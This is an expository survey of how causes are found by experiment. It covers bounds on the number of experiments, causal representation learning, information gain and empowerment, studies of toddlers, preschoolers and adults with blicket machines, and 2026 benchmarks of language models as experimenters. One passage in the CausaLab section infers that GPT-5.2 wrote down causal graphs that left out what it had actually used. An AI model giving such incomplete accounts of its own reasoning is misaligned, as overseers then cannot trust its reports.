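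Randomising a variable cuts the arrows into it, so anything that still covaries with it must be one of its effects. The same data show which of the other variables are directly linked, though not always in which direction. After N − 1 experiments on N variables, the researcher knows every link and has randomised at least one end of each, which is enough to work out the directions. Fewer experiments leave two variables unrandomised. If both affect all the others, every experiment will show a link between the two but not its direction.

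A more obvious procedure is to test each pair of variables separately while holding all the others at every possible combination of values. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, that could take 45 × 3⁸ = 295,245 experiments, compared with N − 1 = 9. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results cannot reduce the number below N − 1 in the worst case, though it may in ordinary cases. Hidden common causes generally increase the number, because a correlation between two variables that nobody has randomised then no longer establishes a direct link. Eberhardt and colleagues had no bound for this case.

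Researchers need fewer experiments if they randomise several variables at once, independently of one another. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show that log₂N + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough for N variables and sometimes necessary. An experiment that randomises one variable of a pair tests whether that variable affects the other, and an experiment that randomises neither tests whether the two have a direct link. An experiment that randomises both reveals nothing about the pair, because randomising both cuts any causal link between them.

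With four genes, the formula gives three experiments:

| Pair | Randomise A and B | Randomise A and C | Only observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Nothing | Does A affect B? | Link? |
| A, C | Does A affect C? | Nothing | Link? |
| A, D | Does A affect D? | Does A affect D? | Link? |
| B, C | Does B affect C? | Does C affect B? | Link? |
| B, D | Does B affect D? | Link? | Link? |
| C, D | Link? | Does C affect D? | Link? |

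Suppose that D directly affects the other three genes, C affects B and A, and B affects A. In the first experiment, C and D covary, but neither covaries with A or B. So C and D are linked, and neither A nor B affects them. In the second experiment, C covaries with B but not with D, so C affects B, and the link between C and D must run from D to C. B and D still covary once C is known, so they are also linked, and that link must run from D to B because B does not affect D.

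The order of B, C and D is now settled. A has no effects, but both experiments cut every arrow into A, so each of the other three genes may or may not affect it. That leaves eight possible graphs. Observing all four genes without randomising any shows that A has a link to each of the others, and since A has no effects, all three arrows must point to A.

Randomising A, B and C one at a time would also have taken three experiments. Randomising several variables at once first reduces the number of experiments at five variables, from four to three, and the difference grows quickly. Ten variables need four experiments instead of nine, and a thousand need ten instead of 999. But if an experimenter can randomise at most 8 of 64 variables at a time, the formula in the same paper gives 19 experiments, compared with 7 without that limit and 63 for one at a time.

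Soft interventions, which leave the arrows into a variable intact, can reduce the number further. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, show that a single experiment is enough if a researcher can apply independent soft interventions to many variables at once. Suppose that income and education are directly linked, and that the researcher adds random sums to people's earnings. If income affects education, the sums will correlate with education. If education affects income, they will not, but among people with the same total income, those who received larger sums will tend to have less education, because income is then a collider. However, soft interventions leave confounding in place, and the test needs more data because it compares people within many small groups.

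Changes that nobody designed can also reveal causal relations. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that a base environment and two others are enough to identify a causal graph of any size, even if the mechanisms are non-linear. The mechanisms must stay the same while the noise in *every* variable changes sufficiently, and the data must include all the common causes. This result is consistent with the logarithmic bound, because an environment that disturbs every variable while leaving all the arrows intact resembles a set of simultaneous soft interventions. Such environments are hard to find, and Montagna and Locatello tested their method only on synthetic data.

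All these bounds are on the number of experiments, not the number of observations. When variables have many links, the tests must compare cases that agree on many other variables, and few such cases may exist. A plan with four experiments could therefore need more data in total than one with nine.

### Interventions on learned features

The bounds also assume that the researcher already has a list of variables. A camera supplies only pixels, so a learner must construct features, such as the position of a cup, before it can determine which ones affect others. *Causal representation learning* attempts to recover both the variables and their graph from raw data.

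The learner doesn't know which variables an intervention has changed. Suppose the underlying quantities are U and V, which are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. The combinations (U + V)/√2 and (U − V)/√2 are also independent and Gaussian with that variance, so the learner can't tell from observation alone which pair is the underlying one. An experiment that shifts U alone shifts both combinations, so a learner that took the combinations to be the underlying quantities would conclude that the experiment had changed two variables.

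Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that if each intervention changes a single variable, knowing which experiments act on the same variable amounts to knowing the targets themselves, apart from their names. This knowledge would help, but a method that assumes it treats much of the problem as already solved.

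The logarithmic bound largely holds for linear systems. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that a number of interventions proportional to log d is enough to identify d hidden variables, their graph and the targets of the interventions. If each intervention changed only one variable, the number would have to grow in proportion to d. For every two variables, one intervention must target the first but not the second, and another must target the second but not the first. For example, six interventions can meet this condition for 20 variables if each variable is targeted by a different set of three interventions. The proof also requires data collected without interventions, and noise levels that change by a different ratio for each variable. The raw data must be an exact linear mixture of the variables, which is far from true of photographs.

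Ng and colleagues allow almost any smooth, reversible relation between the variables and the raw data, and soft interventions on unknown sets of variables, but their method needs more environments. For ten variables in a chain, one condition of their theorem requires 30 suitably different environments, and another requires more. Even then, the method recovers the graph exactly but not always the variables. A learned feature may still be a mixture of a variable and any of its parents that also directly affect all of its children. For example, if pressure affects rain and rain affects nothing else in the model, the learned graph will have the correct arrow between them, but the learned "rain" feature may be part rain and part pressure.

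### Choosing the next experiment

The bounds describe the worst case. In practice some experiments reveal far more than others, and a learner needs a way to find them.

Suppose observational data on three genes are consistent with three causal graphs: A → B → C, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C. Randomising B identifies the correct graph, because B then covaries only with C, with both A and C, or only with A, respectively. Randomising A is less useful, because A covaries with B and C in the first graph but with neither in the other two. If the three graphs are equally likely, a researcher who chooses genes at random without repeating any will need about 1.4 experiments on average, while one who starts with B will need only one.

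*Expected information gain* makes this comparison exact. It is the amount by which a test should reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

gain = H(hypothesis) − H(hypothesis | result)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Three equally likely graphs have an entropy of log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

- **Randomise B:** no uncertainty remains, so the gain is 1.58 bits.
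- **Randomise A:** with probability ⅓ no uncertainty remains, and with probability ⅔ two equally likely graphs do, which is one bit. The gain is 1.58 − ⅔ ≈ 0.92 bits.

The calculation gives every difference between the graphs equal weight. If the researcher wants to know only whether A affects C, either test fully answers that question, so she should choose the cheaper one.

Expected information gain is computed over a list of hypotheses. Four variables allow 543 graphs and ten allow more than 10¹⁸, so a learner usually has to approximate the gain. The right hypothesis may also be missing from the list, and even the best experiment can only distinguish between hypotheses that have been listed. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that chooses experiments by approximate information gain and asks a language model for new hypotheses when the existing ones predict badly.

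#### Novelty

Many exploring programs use no hypotheses and seek whatever is new to them. A common method rewards the program for its prediction errors, since a large error suggests that it has something to learn. This works for a lamp with a switch, because the errors disappear as the program learns what the switch does, and it moves on, but the method fails for a television that shows random static. If each dot is black or white with equal probability, the best prediction is ½ and the squared error is always 0.25, so the program keeps receiving the reward and keeps watching. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

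*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports an experiment in which some cells of a grid showed random patterns. A program rewarded for prediction error kept visiting those cells, and its model of the grid stopped improving early. A second program, rewarded for each *reduction* in error after an update, did much better but still ended with a larger error on average than a program that explored at random.

Measuring improvement from a single observation can mislead. Suppose a program gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads, sees heads and raises its prediction to 0.6. Its squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but its expected squared error on the next toss rises from 0.25 to 0.26. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also proposes to reward learning progress, since nothing can make progress on pure noise, but describes robust exploration under noise as an open problem.

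Exact information gain does not have this defect. If every hypothesis on the list implies that the static is random, watching it cannot favour any of them, so the gain is zero however surprising each dot is.

#### Empowerment

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much control an agent has. It is the mutual information between the agent's actions and their outcomes, when the agent varies its actions so as to make that quantity as large as possible:

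I(action; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | action)

Expected information gain is also a mutual information, but between hypotheses and results. The table compares an outcome's uncertainty with the agent's control over it, assuming the agent uses each available setting equally often.

| Device | Uncertainty of the outcome | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp that is always on | 0 bits | 0 bits |
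| One dot of static | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Lamp with a working switch | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Lamp whose switch does the opposite 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Dial with four distinct effects | 2 bits | 2 bits |

An agent that seeks empowerment therefore ignores static and prefers the dial. People seem to value both control and surprise. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), children and adults preferred controllable machines when they had a goal, but shifted towards a random machine when choosing what to play with.

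Mutual information between actions and an outcome implies control only if the actions do not depend on other causes of the outcome. If someone sets a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, for example, the needle's position is informative about the weather but does not affect it.

### Do gaining control and learning causes go together?

In 2024 the psychologist Gopnik argued in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* that an agent that learns an accurate causal model "will necessarily increase" its empowerment, and that an agent that increases its empowerment will come to have a more accurate causal model, even if only an implicit one. Her argument starts from the interventionist view of causation. Seeking empowerment means looking for actions whose variation produces matching variation in outcomes, so it should lead an agent to exactly the relations that interventionists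 call causal. She adds that seeking empowerment spares the agent a search through an enormous number of possible graphs.

The argument is strongest for the link between an action and its outcome. A baby who discovers that kicking moves a mobile gains control and learns a cause at once. But control over an outcome does not require knowing *why* the action works. In Gopnik's example of a gas pedal, engineers create a new causal relation between the pedal and the car's acceleration, and a driver can master it without knowing anything about engines. The driver's empowerment depends only on how the car responds to the pedal, and engines of many designs could respond in the same way. Gopnik could reply that the driver has learned a true, if coarse, causal relation. That seems right, but until a part fails, the driver could also believe something quite false about the engine without losing any control.

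Empowerment can also grow without learning. If a mechanic repairs a faulty pedal overnight, the driver has more control in the morning but knows nothing new. Gopnik accepts that agents can gain empowerment by changing the world, as engineers do, as well as by understanding it. The link between empowerment and learning is therefore weaker than "necessarily" implies.

Causes that nobody can control are a problem for the other half of the claim. Learning that the moon causes the tides doesn't give anyone control over the tides, because nobody can move the moon. Gopnik, following Woodward, answers that the intervention can be theoretical. A theoretical intervention is enough to make the relation causal, but empowerment concerns only the actions an agent can actually take.

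Understanding the tides gives a sailor more control over when the ship reaches harbour, but that control comes from predicting them. A sailor who predicted the tides equally well from the brightness of the night would gain just as much. Knowing the cause would add something only if the correlation between brightness and tides stopped holding.

The two guides can lead to different experiments. The gardener with an old-fashioned bulb on a dimmer can already fully control whether the flower opens, so an agent that sought only control over the flower would have no reason to put a heater in a dark room to test whether warmth alone opens it. Yet that test has an expected information gain of one bit if light and warmth are equally likely to be the cause. The result wouldn't help the gardener control the flower until the bulb failed and was replaced with an LED, which gives the same light with much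 less warmth.

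## How well do people and language models find causes by experimenting?

Psychologists often study how people find causes with a *blicket detector*, a machine that lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. Suppose a red block is a blicket and a blue one isn't, but a child always puts them on the machine together. The blue block then predicts the light as well as the red one does. Putting the blue block on alone would show that it doesn't cause the light.

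Experimenters can also vary the rule that starts the machine. Under a *disjunctive* rule, any one blicket is enough. Under a *conjunctive* rule, the machine needs all the blickets at once, so testing objects one at a time never starts it. A 2014 study found that preschoolers readily inferred a conjunctive rule when the evidence supported it, whereas adults tended to assume that one blicket was enough. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* that adults in such studies watched a fixed series of demonstrations and could not run their own tests.

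### Toddlers who predict an event but do not try to cause it

To test a predictive relation, a learner first has to realize that acting on it might do something. Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010), in *Just do it?*, found that two-year-olds often don't realize this. They tested 18 toddlers (average age 24 months) and 18 preschoolers (average age 47 months). Each child watched a block slide across a stage, apparently by itself, until it touched a base. A wire ran from the base to a toy plane, which lit up and spun as soon as the block made contact.

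After four repetitions, the children saw a trial in which the block touched the base but the plane stayed still. In each age group, 16 of the 18 children looked at the plane on this trial or a later one like it, so they had learned to expect it to start. The experimenter then gave each child the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?"

| | Toddlers | Preschoolers |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the plane in advance | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
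| Moved the block to the base unprompted, within a minute | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Looked at the plane after moving the block, prompted or not | 0 of 14 | 14 of 16 |

The last row includes children who moved the block only after the experimenter had shown them most of the movement. Fourteen toddlers did so, but none of them looked to see whether the plane would start. They were not bored with the plane, since all the children repeatedly used the block to start it after the experimenter later showed them that this worked.

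Toddlers succeeded in three other versions of the experiment: one where they saw a person push the block, one where the objects touched directly, and one where an adult described the events in causal language, such as "make it go". Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise report that toddlers act on a predictive relation only in a few contexts, such as when an agent starts the event.

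The block did not start the plane, so the toddlers who did nothing were not wrong about it. A hidden assistant moved the block with a lever and switched on the plane, which gave the two a common cause, like the barometer and the rain. But the preschoolers were still sensible to move the block, because doing so distinguishes a cause from a sign of a common cause and took little effort.

In a related experiment that Bonawitz and colleagues mention, rats learned that a light came before both a tone and food. The rats expected food when they heard the tone, but not when they had caused it by pressing a lever. This resembles the difference between seeing a low barometer reading and setting one, although other researchers dispute that interpretation. Bonawitz and colleagues knew of no study in which an animal had invented a new intervention after only observing that one event predicted another.

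### Preschoolers who explore when evidence is confounded

Older children seem to notice when they haven't seen enough to know what causes what. Schulz and Bonawitz, in *Serious fun* (2007), showed 64 preschoolers a red box with two levers. One lever made a toy duck pop up, and the other made a straw puppet pop up. In the confounded condition, the child and the experimenter pressed both levers at the same moment, three times, so the child could not tell which lever worked which toy. In three other conditions, the child also saw each lever pressed separately at least once.

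The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box and left the child to play with either box for a minute. Children usually prefer a new toy. In two of the three unconfounded conditions they played longer with the yellow box, and in the third they played about equally with both. In the confounded condition they played longer with the red box.

The unconfounded conditions rule out several simpler explanations, because each matched the confounded condition in a different respect, such as how often the toys popped up, the number of trials, or whether the child had already pressed a lever alone. The ambiguity of the evidence therefore seems to explain why the results differed between the confounded and unconfounded conditions.

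Of the 16 children in the confounded condition, 12 pressed each lever separately while playing, which was enough to show what each lever did. This is weaker evidence of deliberate testing than the children's choice of box, because a child could press the levers one at a time without meaning to test them. Schulz and Bonawitz did not test whether the children had learned which lever worked which toy. They note that most of the children were visitors to a science museum, a setting that encourages exploration.

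### Adults who run, watch or propose tests

Samiei and colleagues gave adults the control that earlier blicket studies had not. They recruited 306 people aged 22 to 35 to play an online version in which the blickets were called "nexioms". Two of the four objects were nexioms. For half of the players, either nexiom alone started the machine, and for the other half, both were needed.

There were three groups of 102 players each. *Explorers* tested any combination of objects they liked and stopped when they wanted. *Watchers* each saw all of one explorer's tests and their results. *Proposers* suggested tests of their own but saw the results of a matched explorer's tests instead. Everyone then said which objects were nexioms and chose between the two rules. The table gives the share of correct answers when the machine needed both nexioms.

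| | Exact set of objects | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Watchers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Explorers did better than watchers even though both saw the same evidence. With 51 people in each condition, the gap of 0.24 in identifying the objects is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Samiei and colleagues suggest that explorers could test their own hypotheses, while watchers might never see theirs tested. Watchers may also have paid less attention because they had nothing to do.

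#### Why the proposers did so badly

The proposers were right 12% of the time, about as often as if they had been guessing. A proposer who ignored the results and picked one of the 16 possible sets of objects at random would be right 6% of the time, or 17% if they knew that there were two nexioms and picked a pair at random.

Samiei and colleagues conclude that thinking up tests is not enough, and that learners need to see the outcomes of the tests they choose. That is plausible, but how far the figure supports it depends on whether proposers could tell which test each result came from. If a proposer suggests the two true nexioms together while the matched explorer tests only one of them, the machine stays off. A proposer who takes this as the result of their own test will reject the correct pair. The low score would then come from misleading feedback and be weak evidence about the value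 of planning a test.

If proposers could see which objects the explorer had tested, they had at least as much information as the watchers. The fall from 0.45 to 0.12 would then mean that people do worse when they plan one test while following someone else's than when they just watch, perhaps because they confuse the two tests. Neither interpretation suggests that planning is useless to someone who then sees the result of the test they planned. A better check of whether planning helps would be to have a group propose a test, watch someone else carry out that same test and learn its result.

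#### Why two causes together are harder to find

Explorers ran an average of 9.6 tests when the machine needed both nexioms, compared with 6.4 when either was enough. Counting the possibilities explains much of this difference. A player might start by testing the four objects one at a time. If either nexiom is enough, the machine lights up for two of them, and the player knows both the objects and the rule. If the machine needs both, all four tests fail, which leaves eleven groups of two or more objects that it might need. Three more tests cannot always identify the right group, because they have only eight possible patterns of results.

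Some players seem to have stopped too soon. The 34 explorers who got both the objects and the conjunctive rule right ran 11.2 tests on average. Since the average for all 51 was 9.6, the other 17 must have averaged only about six. Players lost nothing by testing here, unlike in the beekeeper game, so the kind of fear of losses that led to that learning trap cannot explain why they stopped.

#### Language models at the same task

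Samiei and colleagues also gave the task to six language models. Each played 24 games under each rule, and the table shows how often each model got both the objects and the rule right.

| | Machine needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adult explorers | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
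| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% |

All six, like the adults, did better when either object alone was enough. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found the same bias in language-model agents.

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models did worse than the "top human" players when the machine needed both objects. But they defined top players as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 was more accurate than the average human explorer and used slightly fewer tests in the games it solved (10.4 against 11.2). The model percentages are less certain than they appear, because the 24 games were only six arrangements repeated four times, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. All six models are now well behind the strongest available.

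### Learning to experiment from recordings

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how language models could learn to experiment even though they learn mostly by predicting recorded text. A learner that only watches cannot always find the causes in a new system. But it can learn a procedure for finding them by imitating an expert who first experiments and then uses the results. If the learner can act in the new system, following this procedure will give it the information that the recordings lacked.

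The experiment used simulated systems of five variables, A to E. A neural network learned to copy an expert's actions from recordings. In each recording, the expert set every variable in turn to see what changed, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. D never affected E in these recordings, even indirectly, but in the test D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E.

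The network experimented on the new systems and then earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were much closer to the best possible ones than to those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, it also learned to test only the relevant ones, including in combinations missing from the recordings.

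This was behavioural cloning, the method that failed for the driver with the dashboard light. It worked here because the recordings included the expert's experiments and their results, and because the network could run its own experiments before it had to act on what it had learned. The network learned passively from the recordings, but they contained experimental data. Lampinen and colleagues compare this with reading a scientific paper, where the data come from experiments the reader did not do.

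Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word, played games in which it had to find a cause by experimenting. In each game, one of three properties (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change an object's properties to find out which one mattered. It first saw four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, then played games in which the answer was the third. It did well only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

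These systems were small and simple. Lampinen and colleagues expected that models trained by acting would generally learn better strategies. They also chose Chinchilla's examples based on how well those examples worked on the two familiar properties. Their results show that a passively trained model can learn to experiment, but not that it will experiment well without a good demonstration.

### Benchmarks for language-model experimenters

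Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can design a series of experiments. In each, the model can observe and intervene on a simulated system whose causal graph is hidden. The variables have arbitrary names, or the graph is random, so the model cannot answer by recalling which causes usually go with which effects.

#### Interventions that did not help

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) used linear systems of four to seven variables with Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. The model received between 15 and 50 observations and could then intervene by setting one variable at a time. It was allowed the smallest number of interventions that could determine the causal graph, plus up to two more. It then had to submit the whole graph.

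The baseline was the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers a graph from conditional independences. It was extended with a simple rule to intervene on whichever variable had the most links of unknown direction. *Precision* is the share of submitted arrows that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true arrows that the model submitted. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

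| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Random graphs, without looking at the data | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

GPT-5.4 did no better than random graphs. Random graphs scored as high as 23.6% because the true graphs had many arrows, and a random graph would often contain some of them. The PC algorithm produced fewer wrong arrows than the language models but left many links without a direction.

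Interventions raised the F1 score of PC from 13.6% with observation alone to 42.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.1% with observation alone and 31.7% with interventions. It did well from observation partly because it guessed the direction of links that PC left open, and some of those guesses were right. Interventions should have let it determine these directions instead of guessing, but its score did not rise.

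Access to statistical tests did not help the models either. Models with access ran more tests on the data they already had, intervened less and submitted fewer arrows. But on the two levels with the fewest observations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than PC, which makes many errors when data are scarce.

Deb and colleagues used only eight graphs per level and one set of instructions for each way of running the models, and present the results mainly as a check on the benchmark. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have since appeared, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

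#### Correct predictions and correct mechanisms

A model could predict well without knowing the causal graph, just as someone with a barometer can predict rain without knowing what causes it. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored prediction and knowledge of the graph separately. In its simulated laboratory, crystals have properties that affect one another and a resonance frequency that depends on some of them. The model reads earlier measurements, adjusts properties of one crystal, then predicts the frequency of another. At each step it also writes down its current hypothesis about the causal graph.

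The interventions are soft, meaning that an adjusted property still depends on its usual causes. The table shows results for GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, on six-variable systems.

| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1, direct causes of frequency | F1, all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 observations | 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 20 observations | 92% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 5 observations and 5 interventions | 74% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
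| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The middle column shows that, from observation alone, GPT-5.2 found all the direct causes of the frequency and their weights. The arrows it missed were between the other properties, and it did not need them to predict the frequency of a crystal whose properties it could see. Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite the scores of 92% for predictions and 0.47 for the graph as evidence that a model can predict correctly without discovering the mechanism.

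Observation was enough for this because the frequency did not affect any other property in these systems. Effects of the target are often the spurious features that are easiest to mistake for causes. In a variant where the frequency could affect other properties, GPT-5-mini's F1 for the direct causes fell from 0.68 to 0.58. The share of its predictions that were correct rose from 24% to 36%, probably because the frequency had fewer causes in that variant.

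The last row of the table is harder to explain. GPT-5.2 calculated 82% of the frequencies correctly and is unlikely to have done so from the wrong causes, so the graphs it wrote down probably left out much of what it had used. A low graph score can therefore reflect poor reporting as well as poor understanding.

Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a series of interventions designed to be informative, instead of letting it choose its own. On systems of four variables, its share of correct predictions rose from 48% to 90%, but its F1 for the whole graph fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73. Adults who watched another person's tests did worse than those who ran them, but an ordinary player had chosen those tests, so they were not designed to be informative as the model's were.

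Many failures came from stopping early. On four- and five-variable systems, both successful and failed attempts left about half of the interventions unused, and failed attempts typically ended with a graph and equation that contradicted the data the model had collected. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised correct predictions on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. This is a gain of only six tasks out of about 50, which could be chance, but the check takes little compute and targets an error that is clear in the records.

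The benchmark also covered Qwen3.5, with and without extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 was the strongest model tested, but its accuracy fell from 100% on systems of three variables to 64% on systems of seven. Newer, stronger models have since appeared.

#### Models that do not hold other variables fixed

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests several of the newer models in a simulation that resembles the experiments websites run on their users. A model has to find the direct causes of one outcome and estimate the size of each effect. It has a budget for observations and experiments, and experiments cost more per case.

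Liu and colleagues call an experiment controlled if it changes one variable while holding the others fixed. Without this control, an indirect cause can look like a direct one. A simple statistical procedure that runs one controlled experiment per candidate found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials on the standard budget, so the tasks are solvable.

They tested thirteen models or settings:

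- **Anthropic:** Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without extended thinking, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1
- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra
- **Google:** Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview
- **DeepSeek:** V4 Pro
- **Alibaba:** Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max

Six models attempted a set of 15 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in all of them. We can therefore be 95% confident that its success rate on tasks of this kind is above about 82%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93%, while the two weakest models scored 33% and 13%. Two of the six ran about ten controlled experiments per task, and the other four ran at most one. These results show that some language models can now find causes by experimenting in small linear systems where every variable is visible and there are no hidden common causes.

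Liu and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.6 more closely, testing separately how well it designs experiments and how well it interprets them. When they gave it the results of controlled experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks, compared with 9 when the experiments had let the other variables respond. In a separate test, they told it the causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect, and it ran no controlled experiments in 15 tasks.

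Of the errors in 3,779 recorded attempts by all the models, 94.5% were attributed to poor experimental design, such as never testing a candidate or testing it without controls, and the rest to misreading good evidence. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the classification counts only experiments as tests. If a model reached its answer by analysing observations, the candidate counts as "never tested", although such an analysis could sometimes give the right answer because every variable in these systems was visible. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are better evidence that design is the weak point, because they come from changing what the model had to do.

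Increasing the model's budget 125-fold raised exact success from 17% to 78%, but the model still rarely ran controlled experiments. It ran one in 15% of attempts with the largest budget and in none with smaller budgets. Basic statistical tools raised success as much without a larger budget, because the model used them to analyse observations, which use little of the budget. This differs from what Deb and colleagues found, perhaps because finding the causes of one outcome is easier than recovering a whole graph.

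Two other changes did lead to controlled experiments. One was limiting how many cases the model could buy at once, which raised success from 21% to 64%. The best limit was close to the number of cases a single test needed, so it effectively set the sample size for the model.

The other was a five-step procedure written into the instructions. With it, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran 2.7 to 4.5 per task and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the ability, since GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without being told what to do. However, two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted scored 60% and 53%, lower than two of the three instructed models. A good written procedure therefore seems to supply at least part of the ability too.

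## Does prediction in new conditions need causal features?

Discovering causes takes experiments or strong assumptions, and someone who only wants a forecast may not need to know the causes. But a predictor often has to work in environments that differ from those in its training data, and many researchers have argued that only causal features are reliable there.

### Protection against the worst case

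The argument for causal features is easiest to see in the earlier example with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the target. There Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance v. If v is 1 in the training data, the best predictor is ½X₁ + ½X₂. Its error variance in a new environment is (1 + v)/4:

| Noise in X₂ (v) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of ½X₁ + ½X₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 2.75 | 25.25 |
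| Error of X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who knows that v will stay below 3 should use both features. If v has no upper limit, any nonzero weight b on X₂ can make the error arbitrarily large, because it adds b²v to the error.

Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the general result for linear models. The causal weights are the solution to

minimise over b: max_{e ∈ F} E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²]

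Here F contains every environment that neither acts directly on the target nor changes how the features produce it. These environments can change the features by any amount. The causal predictor therefore has the smallest worst-case error, but as the table shows, it can do worse than other predictors in every environment we actually encounter.

### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* is a compromise for shifts of limited strength. It uses an *anchor*, a recorded variable such as a region or a price that affects the others but is not affected by them. Suppose X is the amount of fertiliser a farm uses and Y is its harvest. The anchor A is the local discount on fertiliser, and H is the farmer's skill, which nobody has recorded. All are measured from their averages, A and H are independent with variance 1, and

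X := A + H

Y := X + H

One more unit of fertiliser raises the harvest by one unit. An ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.5, because farms that use more fertiliser also tend to have better farmers. If we predict the harvest as bX, the error is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H. Anchor regression puts a weight γ on the part of the error that the anchor predicts:

minimise over b: (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)²

The solution is b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ). Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. As γ grows, b approaches the causal effect of 1, because the discount is a valid instrument here. The table gives the mean squared error when discounts in a new environment have a mean square of 1 (as in the training data), 9 or 100.

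| Method | Slope b | Discounts as before | Mean square of 9 | Mean square of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 9) | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Causal effect (γ → ∞) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A theorem that Bühlmann reviews explains the middle row. It shows that anchor regression minimises the largest error over all shifts up to γ times as strong, in mean square, as those the anchor caused in training. A researcher can therefore choose γ by deciding how strong a shift to prepare for, or by testing different values on environments left out of the training data.

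The guarantee still holds if the anchor affects the target directly, although anchor regression then generally can't recover the causal effect. But the guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the anchor has already moved the data, so it doesn't cover a rise in farmers' skill. If average skill rose by two units and discounts stayed as before, the error would be 1.5 with the ordinary slope and 5 with the causal one.

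### An agent that adapts to every shift

A fixed formula has to work without any information about what has changed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that knows what has changed and can adjust its decisions. Its *regret* is the difference between the best expected outcome and the one it achieves. They prove that if an agent has no regret under a large enough set of shifts, its decisions determine the whole causal model of the variables that matter to the outcome, including the graph and the probabilities. The theorem has several conditions:

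- The agent's decision affects the outcome but not the environment. This covers forecasting and classification but not most control problems, such as driving.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single decision is always best.
- The shifts include every change to a variable that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing it or moving it by a set amount, and every random mixture of such changes. They also apply to variables the agent can't observe.
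- The model is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable affects how much the outcome varies but not its average.

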